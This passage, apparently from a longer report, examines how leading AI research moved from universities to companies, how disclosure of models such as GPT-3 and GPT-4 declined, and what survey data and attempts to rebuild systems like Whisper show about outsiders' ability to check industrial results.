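In 2016 Google replaced its phrase-based translation system with a neural network, which Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) described in detail in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*. The paper gives the number of layers, the learning rates, how the team split the network across processors, and the formula for choosing among candidate translations. It also reports that an extra training stage raised the system's BLEU score, which measures how closely a machine's output matches human translations, but human raters saw no improvement.

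The researchers trained on both public data and Google's own. The public English–French set had 36 million sentence pairs, and Google's collections for a given language pair were 100 to 1,000 times larger than the public ones. Outsiders could try the same method on the public set and compare scores, although training one basic model took 96 graphics processors about six days. The more famous result, an average of 60% fewer translation errors than Google's old system, was harder to check because it relied on private data and Google's human raters. It was also measured on isolated simple sentences. Anyone could type a sentence into Google Translate and judge the output, but they could not find out how much of the improvement came from the new design and how much from the data.

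The same thing happened in vision a year later. The public ImageNet training set had stayed at about a million images, while *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2017) used 300 million, derived from the data behind Google's image search. Software had labelled these images using clues from web pages, the links between pages and users' behaviour. The software got about 20% of the labels wrong, confusing tortoises with tortoise-shell glasses, for example.

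Training on these images took 50 graphics processors about two months, and the team ran out of time after four of the ten planned passes through the data. A network trained only on ImageNet classified 77.5% of ImageNet's validation images correctly on its first guess. Training the same kind of network on Google's images first raised this modestly, to 79.2%. Performance on the tasks the team studied rose with the logarithm of the amount of data, so each tenfold increase in data improved performance by roughly the same amount.

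An earlier study with 100 million public photos from Flickr had found that performance stopped improving. Sun and colleagues suggested that the Flickr photos were less varied and had worse labels, and that the earlier networks were too small to benefit. Outsiders could test the effect of network size by training a bigger network on the Flickr photos. But they would have needed Google's images to properly test the effect of variety and label quality, so this is a clear case of the experimenter's regress.

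In the same paper, Sun and colleagues report that 890 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images have near-duplicates in its training set, a flaw that any researcher with a copy of ImageNet could find. They also say that removing near-duplicates between Google's images and the test sets made little difference, but nobody outside Google could confirm this because they couldn't search Google's images.

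Later work relied on the same images. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) describes papers that trained networks on Google's private set, then adapted them to public tests of classification, object detection and human pose. It also covers research that used Instagram photos in this way. Researchers cannot collect Instagram's public photos in bulk for their own work, although anyone with an account can view them.

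Two of the four researchers on the 2017 paper also had posts at Carnegie Mellon University, so academics could work with the private images if they joined Google part-time. The paper's summary ends with the hope that the vision community will build larger datasets together. University groups and others have since made open replacements for some private collections.

### GPT-3 behind an API

In 2018 Google published BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, along with its weights. It became the de facto standard for research and industry, according to Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021) in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*. Training it took more computing power than many university groups had, but they could all download it and study its inner workings.

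OpenAI, then a young research laboratory, was more hesitant to release its work. In 2019 it built GPT-2, which could write coherent paragraphs. It worried that people would use the model for things like phishing emails, so it released larger and larger versions over several months. OpenAI (2024) later told an American government agency that it published the full weights because it had seen no significant misuse.

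GPT-3 followed in 2020 with 175 billion parameters, up from GPT-2's 1.5 billion. OpenAI described it fully by later standards. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) lists the dimensions of eight models of different sizes and the sources of the training text. 60% of that text came from a filtered version of Common Crawl, a public copy of much of the web. The paper gives less detail about some other sources, such as "two internet-based books corpora".

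Readers could work out the training compute from these figures. As a rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, a token being a word or part of a word. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ operations

A machine that performed a thousand trillion operations a second would need about ten years.

The paper also reports that a bug in the filter meant to remove benchmark questions from the training text left some in, and that retraining the model would have cost too much. The researchers estimated the effect, then left out some suspect results and marked others with an asterisk. Outsiders know about this flaw because OpenAI told them. The team might have fixed the bug and retrained the model if training had cost a tenth as much, so scale made the result harder to correct even for the people who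 had produced it.

GPT-3's size also made neutral scoring harder. DARPA had set up this method to prevent fraud, and it depended on a referee who could handle the system being tested. Organisers of some benchmarks keep the test answers private and score models on their own server. GPT-3 was often too large to fit on the server, so for most of these benchmarks OpenAI scored it on the development set, the questions meant for tuning a system. OpenAI submitted results to the test server for only a few, including SuperGLUE, a well-known set of language tasks.

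In June 2020 OpenAI offered access to GPT-3 through an API, at first only to approved users, and did not publish the model's weights. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons. Selling access would help pay for its research. The models were so expensive to run that few organisations besides large companies could have used the weights. OpenAI could also cut off people who misused the API, but it could not take back published weights.

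OpenAI also set up an academic access programme, which by September 2020 had tens of thousands of applicants and a "very limited number" of researchers. It gave priority to work on fairness and representation. These are reasonable subjects, but the company was now choosing which questions outsiders could ask about its model. In a separate announcement that month, OpenAI (2020) said it had licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products and services.

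### The GPT-4 report

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains many pages of exam results but withholds the model's size and design, the hardware, the training compute, how OpenAI put together the data, and the training method. OpenAI says that GPT-4 is a Transformer, the type of network Google researchers introduced in 2017, and that the training text included public and licensed data. It attributes the omissions to "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

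The omissions affect even the scientific results that OpenAI chose to present. For example, the company predicted GPT-4's performance from much smaller models, some trained with less than a ten-thousandth of the compute. The graph shows a smooth curve through the small models, with GPT-4 almost exactly on it. But the scale sets GPT-4's compute to 1, so readers can see the shape of the relationship without learning how much compute any model used. They also cannot calculate GPT-4's compute, as they could for GPT-3, because the report gives neither the number of parameters nor the number of tokens.

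OpenAI did disclose that parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of test tasks, had accidentally got into the training data, so it left those results out. It also said that it was committed to independent auditing and would give more technical details to additional third parties, who could advise it on how to weigh scientific openness against competition and safety. Under this arrangement, outsiders would need OpenAI's invitation to check its work.

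The table shows how the ingredients went out of reach.

| | Training data | Training compute | Code or trained model | Description of the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | Open to researchers | Two gaming cards, under a week | Code public | Full |
| Google's neural translation, 2016 | Public for some tests, private for the product | 96 processors, about six days for a basic model | Online service | Detailed |
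| Google's 300 million images, 2017 | Private | 50 processors, two months | Inside Google | Detailed |
| GPT-3, 2020 | Partly private, with sources listed | About 3 × 10²³ operations | API | Detailed |
| GPT-4, 2023 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | API and chat service | Very little |

The largest language models have clearly become less open, but the decline has not been steady across the field. Google published BERT's weights a year after the paper on the private images, and OpenAI has continued to publish the weights of some models, including Whisper.

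Disclosure has not recovered since. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores leading developers on 100 points, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40. The companies were most secretive about their training data and training compute, both missing from the GPT-4 report. The fall probably exaggerates the decline in disclosure, because Stanford CRFM, the research centre behind the index, made several criteria stricter, added new ones, and scored four of the 13 companies for the first time (*The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

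Companies' scores also vary widely around the average. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that the best companies scored around 75 and those in the middle around 35. A gap that wide would be unexpected if every company faced the same commercial pressure to hide things, so secrecy must be partly a choice.

Companies still publish research. For example, the full Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis is public, although the weights of Claude, which helped to find it, are not. Mathematicians don't need the model to check the proof, but anyone who wants to know how the model came to have an ability or a flaw does need it.

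### Why the work moved

The usual explanation for the move into companies is the amount of engineering the research requires. In the workshop report *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), one participant compared GPT-3 to a particle accelerator experiment, because separate teams have to build the computing infrastructure, develop the algorithms, run the experiments and probe the model for problems. The Becker Friedman Institute also argues that few universities can match the fixed costs of modern AI.

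Engineering scale convincingly explains GPT-3 but not the sale of Hinton's company. In 2012 the best vision result in the world needed two gaming cards, so the researchers could have continued at a university. The 50 to 96 processors used in 2016 and 2017 were too many for most single groups, but a large university's shared cluster could probably have provided them. Scale therefore better explains why the leading work stayed in companies than why it moved there. The expectation of greater scale may still have mattered in 2013, since Hinton said he wanted to see what far more computation could do.

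Private data also drew researchers to companies. Jurowetzki and colleagues note that companies already had large datasets from their ordinary business, and that technical, data protection and privacy problems make these hard to share with academics. Google, for example, could not easily have published its users' search behaviour. But training on 300 million private images added less than two percentage points to accuracy on ImageNet, and most of GPT-3's training mix came from a public crawl of the web, so a lack of private data alone did not keep universities out of this research.

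Pay also rose faster in industry than in academia. The earnings of the top 1% of AI researchers in industry rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in the years after AlexNet, while top academic salaries rose from $301,000 to $392,000, according to the institute's figures in 2015 dollars. Jurowetzki and colleagues had earlier found that deep learning researchers and those with more influential papers were the most likely to leave for industry. Wanting bigger computers could explain this, and so could companies bidding for them. The study had no salary data and could not properly separate the two explanations.

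It may not be possible to separate money and research as motives even in a single person. Hinton founded a company to get a better price, then turned down a higher one for the sake of his research. Lewis-Kraus, a journalist who wrote about Google's translation project for the *New York Times*, blamed corporate promises of "resources and freedom" for thinning out the top academic departments.

Companies offered the researchers they recruited freedom to publish. Jurowetzki and colleagues suggest they did this because it attracts people who want academic esteem, and because companies gain when others adopt their tools. The first popular software frameworks for deep learning, Theano and Caffe, came from universities. By 2021 the most popular were TensorFlow from Google and PyTorch from Facebook, both free for academics to use. If openness was partly a way to recruit people and set standards,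 companies had reason to give it up once its disadvantages outweighed its benefits.

Companies were not completely open before that. In December 2020, the researcher Timnit Gebru lost her post as co-lead of Google's AI ethics team after a dispute with senior managers over a paper on the risks of large language models. According to the Becker Friedman Institute, researchers who moved permanently from universities to industry published 65% fewer papers a year on average and filed far more patents. The public therefore lost some knowledge when researchers moved, even while companies were describing their best systems in detail.

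Universities also kept contributing ideas after the move. Google's translation system relied on attention, a technique published in 2014 by a group at the University of Montreal that lets a network draw on the most relevant words of the original sentence. Google's researchers then built the Transformer around attention and published it, and OpenAI used it for GPT-3 and GPT-4. Much of the technology behind GPT-4, the first largely undescribed model, was therefore public.

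### Why the descriptions stopped

None of these explanations accounts for secrecy, because Google had the engineers, data and highly paid staff in 2016 and still published the details of its translation system.

Commercial competition fits the timing better. Google Translate was valuable to Google as part of a much larger business, and a rival who read the paper would still have lacked the data. GPT-3 was OpenAI's first commercial product, and customers paid for the model itself. By 2023, a detailed recipe for GPT-4 could have saved competitors a lot of money. OpenAI named competition as a reason for withholding details in the GPT-4 report, and it has no obvious motive to invent a reason that makes it look bad.

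OpenAI's safety argument is strongest for withholding the weights. In its 2024 comment, OpenAI says it and Microsoft disrupted state-backed hackers who were using its models, and that they could not have done so if the hackers had run the models on their own machines. OpenAI saw no significant misuse after publishing smaller versions of GPT-2, which is some evidence against this argument, but GPT-2 was a much weaker model.

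The safety argument for withholding is weaker for technical descriptions of models. Knowing the number of parameters in GPT-4 does not help anyone write a phishing email. There is a real concern that technical details could help a careless or hostile group build a similar model, but a group with the necessary money and staff might manage without them. A company worried only about safety could also show the details to trusted academics in confidence. Competition and safety are both reasons to withhold the details, so OpenAI's public statements cannot establish how much each influenced its decision.

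The move to industry and the move to secrecy were therefore separate events. In vision, the leading researchers went to Google in 2013, when it bought Hinton's company. In language, companies had been among the leaders since about 1990. OpenAI began to hold back its largest models in 2020 and stopped describing them in 2023. Cheaper computing for universities might reverse some of the move to industry, but it would not reveal what is in a company's training data. A disclosure rule could reveal that even if no researchers returned to universities.

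## What counts and surveys show about the divide

The histories of speech, vision and language research draw on a few famous systems, which may not be typical. Economists and computer scientists have since counted thousands of models, papers, jobs and patents, and others have asked AI researchers what holds them back. The counts show that companies are far ahead in building large models. But in one of the larger surveys, researchers worried more about finding skilled people and data than about computing power.

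### Who builds the largest models

In 2023 Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson published a comparison of industry and academic AI research in *Science*. According to Eastwood's article from MIT's business school, *Study: Industry now dominates AI research*, the largest models in any given year came from industry 96% of the time. Industry models also led on benchmarks 91% of the time and were on average 29 times larger than academic ones.

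These researchers measured size in parameters, but cost also depends on the amount of training data. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) used training compute instead. From about 650 notable models, it selected those in the top quarter for compute among models of their time. Academic labs made around 65% of these in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s.

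Any such count depends on what makes a model "notable". The dataset includes some models only because many people use them, and many of those come from companies, which already have customers. Besiroglu and colleagues left out the models included only for wide use, so that criterion can't explain the decline.

The most recent figures show a wider divide. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its yearly AI Index, lists 95 notable models from 2025. Companies made 87 of them (91.6%), companies and universities together made five, other organisations two, and academia one. Epoch AI, a research group, picks the models by hand and keeps adding to the list. The chapter lists 50 models from the United States, while Stanford HAI's web summary lists 59. The exact numbers will probably change again, but both versions put industry's share above 90%.

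The gap is narrower in ordinary research. Besiroglu and colleagues found that at NeurIPS in 2021, a leading machine learning conference, teams with industry authors reported hardware about five times as powerful as other teams'. But only around 30% of industry teams had better equipment than the best-equipped academics.

### Where the researchers went

Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson also found that the share of new AI PhDs from North American universities who went into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020.

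*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) is the full study of 42,000 researchers that the Becker Friedman Institute summarised. It links publications to the Census Bureau's employment records, so it can follow people beyond their first jobs and after they stop publishing, when a count of papers would lose them. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. But "industry" here means any employer other than a university or similar school, so it includes hospitals, and researchers over 45 who left academia often went into health care.

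To find out what moving does to a researcher's output, Akcigit and colleagues compared academics who went to industry with academics who changed universities. This is fairer than a comparison with people who stayed put, because everyone in it was willing to change jobs. They matched people by field, age and year, and looked at the change from the year before the move to three years after it. The estimated effects are −1.04 for papers and 1.84 for patents, on a logarithmic scale:

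e^(−1.04) ≈ 0.35 and e^(1.84) ≈ 6.3

That is the source of the institute's figure of a 65% fall in papers. Those who moved to industry also obtained more than six times as many patents as expected from the comparison group. The two groups had followed similar paths before the move, which makes it more likely that the move caused the change. This isn't proof, because someone who has decided to stop writing papers may choose industry for that reason.

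The effect on checking depends on which papers were lost. A researcher who leaves might have written a critique of a company's model or proposed another model, and the study counts each as one paper.

### Who writes the papers

Academics still write most AI papers. According to Stanford HAI, academia produced 68.1% of AI publications worldwide in 2024 and industry 11.5%. Even in the United States, where Akcigit and colleagues found that many people had moved to industry, industry's share of papers rose only from 27% to 32% over roughly two decades.

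Academics have lost ground in topics that need a lot of computing. Besiroglu and colleagues examined about 1.2 million papers from 2012 to 2021 in 25 branches of machine learning. They counted words such as "GPU" (graphics processing unit, the type of chip used for most AI training) and "large-scale" in the abstracts. A 10% rise in such words went with a 1.73% fall in the share of papers by academic-only teams, and a 2.43% fall in language processing. The word list is crude, since it also includes "days" and "memory". The academic-only share also falls when academics write papers with company colleagues, even though those academics are still working on the topic.

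In *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*, Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) studied hundreds of thousands of conference articles from 1995 to 2020. Among papers from 2015, those by industry-only teams were 74% more likely than those by academic-only teams to be in the most-cited 10%. A separate list of notable models included 25 state-of-the-art models from industry teams in 2022 and two from academic teams.

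Academic teams scored higher on novelty, which Liang and colleagues measured by how unusual an article's combination of references is. In 2020 the median academic paper scored 2.8 times as high as the median industry paper. An unusual combination scores high even if it produces nothing useful, so the measure is weak evidence of good ideas. But it suggests that academics were working on different problems, not just smaller versions of the companies' problems.

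Industry's advantage in citations may have since disappeared. Industry alone produced 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2022 and six of the 100 most-cited of 2024, according to Stanford HAI. The 2024 list may change as citations build up. Companies may also have stopped publishing the work that would have attracted the most citations, as OpenAI did when it withheld the details of GPT-4.

Powerful hardware is not necessary for influence either. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, collected 13,921 papers from three leading language conferences between 2020 and 2025. To measure computing power, they multiplied the number of GPUs by the chip's top speed for the 5,360 papers that listed both the type and number of GPUs used. From 2020 to 2023, the best-equipped fifth of these papers had 84 to 90% of the total computing power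 but received 27 to 32% of the citations. After adjustment for topic, year and other factors, ten times as much computing power was associated with a citation rank about 3.5 percentile points higher.

That is encouraging for academics who want other researchers to read their work. But an influential paper can be wrong, and these citation counts don't show whether anybody tested its claims.

### A transparency score with changing questions

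The Foundation Model Transparency Index comes closest to measuring what outsiders can check. Its average score fell from 58 to 40 in 2025, but *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* explains that the index team also made its questions, or indicators, stricter, scored new companies, and changed how it collected the answers.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicators | Original 100 | Same 100 | Revised 100 |
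| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Who gathered the information | The index team | The companies | Seven companies; the index team for the other six |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 40 |

The 2024 rise came largely from companies that published new facts in their reports to the index. The 2025 fall is harder to interpret, so it helps to look at individual companies.

Between 2024 and 2025, Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6 and OpenAI 14. The new questions alone might explain drops of that size. Stanford HAI reports that Meta fell from 60 to 31, which the new questions are less likely to explain. Mistral fell 37 points, but the index team had to gather the company's information itself that year, which may have lowered the score.

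The clearest evidence is that AI21 Labs published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but withheld them in 2025. No change in the questions can explain this. The index also found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions.

### What researchers say holds them back

In 2022 a team at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) surveyed American AI researchers about their own projects. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones. About two thirds of those who completed the survey worked in academia and 29% in industry.

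The survey asked respondents about their most significant project of the past five years. Ninety percent said specialised knowledge, talent or skills had been very or extremely important to its success. Only 52% said the same of large amounts of compute, and 51% of unique data. If their current project's budget doubled, 52% would first hire people, about a fifth would first buy computing power, and a similar share would spend the money on data. Respondents also said they had dropped or turned down projects more often for lack of data or researchers than for lack of compute.

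Academics and industry researchers gave similar answers. Academics reported spending less on their most compute-intensive project, but the two groups reported similar numbers of GPU-hours. An hour on an old GPU counts the same as an hour on a new one, so the similar totals may hide a real gap in compute. Academics were also more likely to say that their need for compute had grown faster than their access to it.

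The main exception was people who already used a lot of compute. They were significantly more worried about running short, and academics who used the most were the most worried. Gelles and colleagues accepted that compute limits work on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots, but thought this affected a small minority of AI researchers.

Compute also mattered to other respondents. In the previous two years, 76% had at least sometimes revised a project because they did not have enough compute, although 43% had never rejected one for that reason. One respondent complained that reviewers reject papers for having too few experiments when the cause is a lack of compute.

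The survey has two weaknesses. The researchers had collected about 31,000 email addresses, so if they wrote to all of them, fewer than 2% replied. The answers also date from before ChatGPT, and the field has changed since. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of papers at eight leading conferences that were on foundation models rose from 2% in 2022 to 35% in 2024.

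### How much hardware academics have

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions in several countries in April 2024. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Better-equipped academics could use four for weeks, or eight to 16 for days. Eighty-five percent of respondents had no budget for cloud computing, and 66% rated their satisfaction with their institution's machines at 3 out of 5 or lower.

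Some respondents also waited two or three days to use GPUs, and 41% said their cluster could not link several machines for a single job, which rules out many larger models. Computing resources varied widely. A respondent in Switzerland expected a shared system with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs, while a professor at an American liberal arts college had one desktop computer with four gaming cards.

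The survey recruited only fifty people, through word of mouth, Twitter and Slack, and they may have been disgruntled. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) still relied on it in November 2026 for data on academics' hardware.

Larger studies of papers had similar results. Hao and colleagues examined several thousand papers on foundation models from 2022 to 2024 and found that accepted papers typically used four GPUs. Language papers have since moved to faster chips. In Chen and colleagues' data, median hardware speed rose from 91 trillion operations a second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, about the speed of four Nvidia A100 GPUs.

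These numbers probably understate what research takes. Only about one foundation model paper in six gives the number of GPUs used, so Hao and colleagues also surveyed 229 first authors. For 140 papers, they could compare the author's answer with the published number. In 46% of those cases the authors had used more GPUs than they published, and in 15% they had used fewer. Some explained that they had run experiments that were not in the paper. Someone who plans a replication from the published number could therefore have too few GPUs.

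*Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research*, a 2024 workshop report for the US National Science Foundation, describes long delays on shared university machines. It also notes that internships and joint projects give some academics access to the computing clusters of Google, Meta and Nvidia. Such access is a doubtful solution for a researcher who wants to criticise the company providing it.

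Public computing is another option. Allen and Taufer report that a pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource supported about 900 research teams and educators across the United States in its first two and a half years. They also report that researchers at the most research-intensive universities made up about 71% of the users of national computing resources between 2014 and 2023. Researchers who are already relatively well equipped may therefore get most of any extra public computing.

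### Why the counts and surveys clash

The studies disagree partly because they cover different research. The counts of notable models cover the most expensive projects, while the CSET survey covers whatever its respondents were working on. Companies could be building nearly all the largest models even if the typical academic has enough hardware for their own projects.

Researchers also choose questions they have enough compute to answer. One respondent to the CSET survey would have liked more compute but was "intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked". Suppose that 30 out of 100 academics would like to train large models, but 25 of them study published models instead because they lack compute. If asked what was delaying their current work, only five would name compute, although the shortage affected the research of all 30. Gelles and colleagues did ask about rejected projects,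 but respondents may not count a project as rejected if they never seriously considered it.

Others may have left academia. In the same survey, people who used more compute were more likely to call it an important factor in leaving academia. Those who left for that reason now answer as industry researchers and may be content.

The kinds of work academics do fit this explanation. Of the academics Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed, 70 to 80% used their GPUs for tasks such as adapting or running existing models, or training small ones. Only 17% trained models with fewer than a billion parameters from scratch. Hao and colleagues found that 49% of foundation model papers were about using trained models and 13% were about the initial training. The papers most often used Meta's Llama models, whose weights anyone can download.

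This does not prove that a shortage of compute caused the choices. Many people find studying what a model does more interesting than training one, and might choose it even with unlimited hardware. Researchers could test the two explanations by asking people what they would work on if compute were free, then giving some of them free compute to see whether they did work on it.

A switch from building models to studying them can also improve scrutiny. Google released BERT's weights in 2018, and by Besiroglu and colleagues' count, the number of NeurIPS papers that studied or built on BERT and its close relatives rose from 20 in 2019 to 65 in 2021. A company's model thus received more outside examination each year, mostly from people who had not trained it. The increase may well also be a sign of academia's growing dependence on industry, which is how Besiroglu and colleagues present it.

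### From participation to scrutiny

Besiroglu and colleagues go furthest in connecting compute to checking. They argue that companies build most of the large models and share less of their work, which probably means less scrutiny from outside. Their evidence for the first claim covers hundreds of models. For the second, they looked at a small sample of 94 NeurIPS papers that presented new models. Academic-only teams released their code about 81% of the time, compared with about 49% for industry-only teams, a figure derived from their statistical model.

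They have no data for the last step. They say that limited sharing "may reduce the extent of external scrutiny" and give plausible reasons to think that academics are especially good critics, such as greater independence and more freedom to publish bad news. No one in this literature has counted the flaws that outsiders found or missed, before or after the leading work moved to industry.

Thompson, one of the three who published in *Science*, gave Eastwood a more specific reason. Someone auditing a company's model for fairness could build a different model for comparison, but would need resources to do it. This reason does not apply to a researcher who sends a model the same job application under two names and compares the answers.

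Scrutiny also comes from outside academia. IBM challenged Microsoft's claim of human parity in speech recognition about five months after Microsoft made it, and Google's researchers reported the near-duplicates in ImageNet. If rival companies checked more while academics checked less, counts of academic papers would show only the academic decline. They also can't show whether academics who test commercial models are testing current versions or ones that few people still use.

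The first half of the four-step argument is stronger than the second. Companies dominate the building of large models, and few academics have the hardware to repeat that work at full scale. The claim that academics therefore cannot find the flaws needs a different kind of evidence.

### What a direct measure would look like

A register of confirmed flaws in well-known models would be the obvious place to start. It would record who found each flaw, how long after release, how serious it was, and whether the finder had the model's weights or only API access. The total alone would be misleading, because it could rise either when models got worse or when more people looked for flaws. The register would therefore also need to record the hours people spent searching.

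It is harder to count the flaws that everybody missed. Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some, mark them, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. For AI models, two teams could search the same model separately. If the first finds *a* flaws, the second finds *b*, and *m* appear on both lists, the estimated total is

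*a* × *b* / *m*

Say one team finds 40 flaws and the other 30, with 12 in common. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%. If it was equally likely to find any flaw, then its 30 flaws are also about 30% of the total, so the total is about 100. Together the teams have found 58, so about 42 remain. In practice, both teams will tend to find the easier flaws. That makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low, so more than 42 probably remain. Researchers who want to know exactly what there was to find can plant flaws in a model themselves.

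The speed of corrections would also be worth measuring. When OpenAI released CLIP, a model that connects images with text, in 2021, researchers credited much of its success to its training objective, the rule that scores its answers during training. Khandelwal and colleagues say that more careful experiments later showed researchers had exaggerated the objective's role, and that this correction took about three years. They suggest that smaller groups would run more such experiments if they thought they could afford the training runs. One case can't show whether corrections have become slower, but researchers might be able to tell from a few hundred dated claims and corrections, sorted by how much access outsiders had.

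Companies already hold some of the necessary data. The revised transparency index covers whether a company pays outsiders for reporting flaws, explains how to report them, and discloses its policy on legal action against researchers who act in good faith. It does not cover how many reports the company received, how many it confirmed, or how many came from universities. Adding those questions would take little effort.

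Without any help from companies, researchers could also take a random sample of claims from the reports that companies publish with new models, and count those that someone outside the company had tested within a year. This would distinguish claims that survived a test from claims that nobody tried to test.

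## Attempts to rebuild or reanalyse industrial results

The second step of the four-step argument is that academics cannot repeat the leading companies' work, partly because of the price of computing. Anyone can estimate that price by counting six operations per parameter for each token, a rule of thumb that works for GPT-3.

### What a full repeat would cost

Chinchilla, a language model that Google's sister company DeepMind described in 2022, has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens:

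6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ operations

Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in a well-run training job. One chip would need about 410,000 hours, which would cost about $820,000 at $2 an hour.

Both the speed and the price are a little optimistic. The speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ is about 40% of the chip's top speed, while *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15 to 35% for this kind of training. *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives $2.74 an hour as the rate in actual transactions in mid-October, and $3.53 as the median advertised rate. With the slower speeds and the $2.74 rate, the bill is between $1.3 million and $3 million.

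A large grant could cover that. The hardware is a bigger problem, because the typical academic in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey could use four GPUs. Four H100s would take almost 12 years even at the faster speed, while 1,000 would take 17 days. Even with enough money and GPUs, academics could not repeat the training exactly, because DeepMind never released the text it used to train Chinchilla.

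Epoch AI lists Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or 850 times Chinchilla's. The same calculation, at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip and $2 an hour, gives 347 million chip-hours and $694 million. Epoch AI's more detailed estimate is 246 million chip-hours and $490 million, which implies that each chip worked about 40% faster than the simple calculation assumes. Epoch AI relied largely on xAI's public statements, which it describes as often vague, so the true figures could be well above or below its estimates.

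An estimate for a second model, GPT-4.5, suggests that the order of magnitude is right. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. The low figures multiply to roughly 90 million chip-hours and the high figures to roughly 400 million. Companies have released stronger models since, but they rarely disclose the training compute.

These sums cover only the final training run. They leave out salaries, the work of collecting and cleaning data, and all earlier computing on small trial runs, failed ideas, artificial training data and unreleased models. Denain and Wu found that final runs made up 9.6% of spending on computing for research and development at OpenAI in 2024, and 22.6% and 12.3% at two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. A group that had to discover everything for itself might therefore spend four to ten times the price of the final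 run on computing.

A group repeating known work should be able to skip many of the experiments. If so, companies that follow the leaders should spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction and Z.ai does not, but Denain and Wu accept that three companies are too few to settle the question. A company can also take a shortcut by training its model on another model's outputs. Anthropic says that MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude, which can be used for this. A model trained this way can repeat the original's mistakes, so it would be a poor independent test.

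### Rebuilding Whisper from public speech

Nobody at a university has tried to rebuild Grok 4, but researchers have rebuilt smaller industrial systems. In speech, the obvious candidate was Whisper, whose weights OpenAI had published without the training data or code.

*Reproducing Whisper-Style Training Using an Open-Source Toolkit and Publicly Available Data* (Peng, Tian and colleagues, 2023) describes the Open Whisper-style Speech Model (OWSM). The team, mostly at Carnegie Mellon University, combined 26 public collections into 180,000 hours of transcribed speech, about a quarter of what OpenAI had used for Whisper. They trained the largest version for about ten days on 64 Nvidia A100 chips, starting from a smaller version that had taken about as long to train. At $2 per chip-hour, the two runs would have cost around $61,000. The team used supercomputers funded by the US National Science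 Foundation.

That version, OWSM v3, has the same basic layout as the medium-sized Whisper model. Their word error rates on English were:

| Test recordings | Whisper medium | OWSM v3 |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, clean | 2.8% | 2.7% |
| LibriSpeech, other | 6.5% | 6.0% |
| Switchboard | 19.4% | 17.2% |
| TED talks | 5.1% | 4.8% |
| Common Voice | 11.9% | 14.5% |
| VoxPopuli | 7.6% | 9.2% |
| FLEURS | 6.4% | 10.9% |
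| Wall Street Journal | 2.9% | 13.4% |

OWSM did better than Whisper on four of the eight tests, but its training data included speech from the same collections as the tests. OpenAI's main claim was that Whisper did well on collections it had not been trained on. The rebuild therefore shows that a university can build a working recogniser of this kind, but it leaves OpenAI's main claim largely untested.

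The Wall Street Journal result is probably due to the collection's transcripts, which are all in capital letters. OWSM learned to recognise the collection and transcribe it in capitals, which it had rarely seen elsewhere in training, and it made many more mistakes. Peng and colleagues planned to fix this by making the transcripts consistent. A reader who saw only the 13.4% figure might have blamed OpenAI's method.

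Other gaps probably come from the amount of data. OWSM had about 300 hours of Polish speech and got 37.0% of words wrong, while Whisper had 4,300 hours and got 6.8% wrong. In Chinese, where OWSM's 16,000 hours were much closer to Whisper's 23,000, OWSM made fewer than half as many errors as Whisper. But it made at least twice as many errors as Whisper on long talks that had not been cut into short pieces.

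Peng and colleagues lacked the resources for several attempts, and they had to restart training by hand after file system and network failures. *OWSM v3.1* (2024) describes a later version that uses a different network design and the same amount of data. Its developers report a better balance of accuracy and speed than Whisper's. Such improvements are useful to people who want a speech recogniser, but each one also makes OWSM less like the system it was meant to reproduce.

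### CLIP, and what outsiders found in LAION-5B

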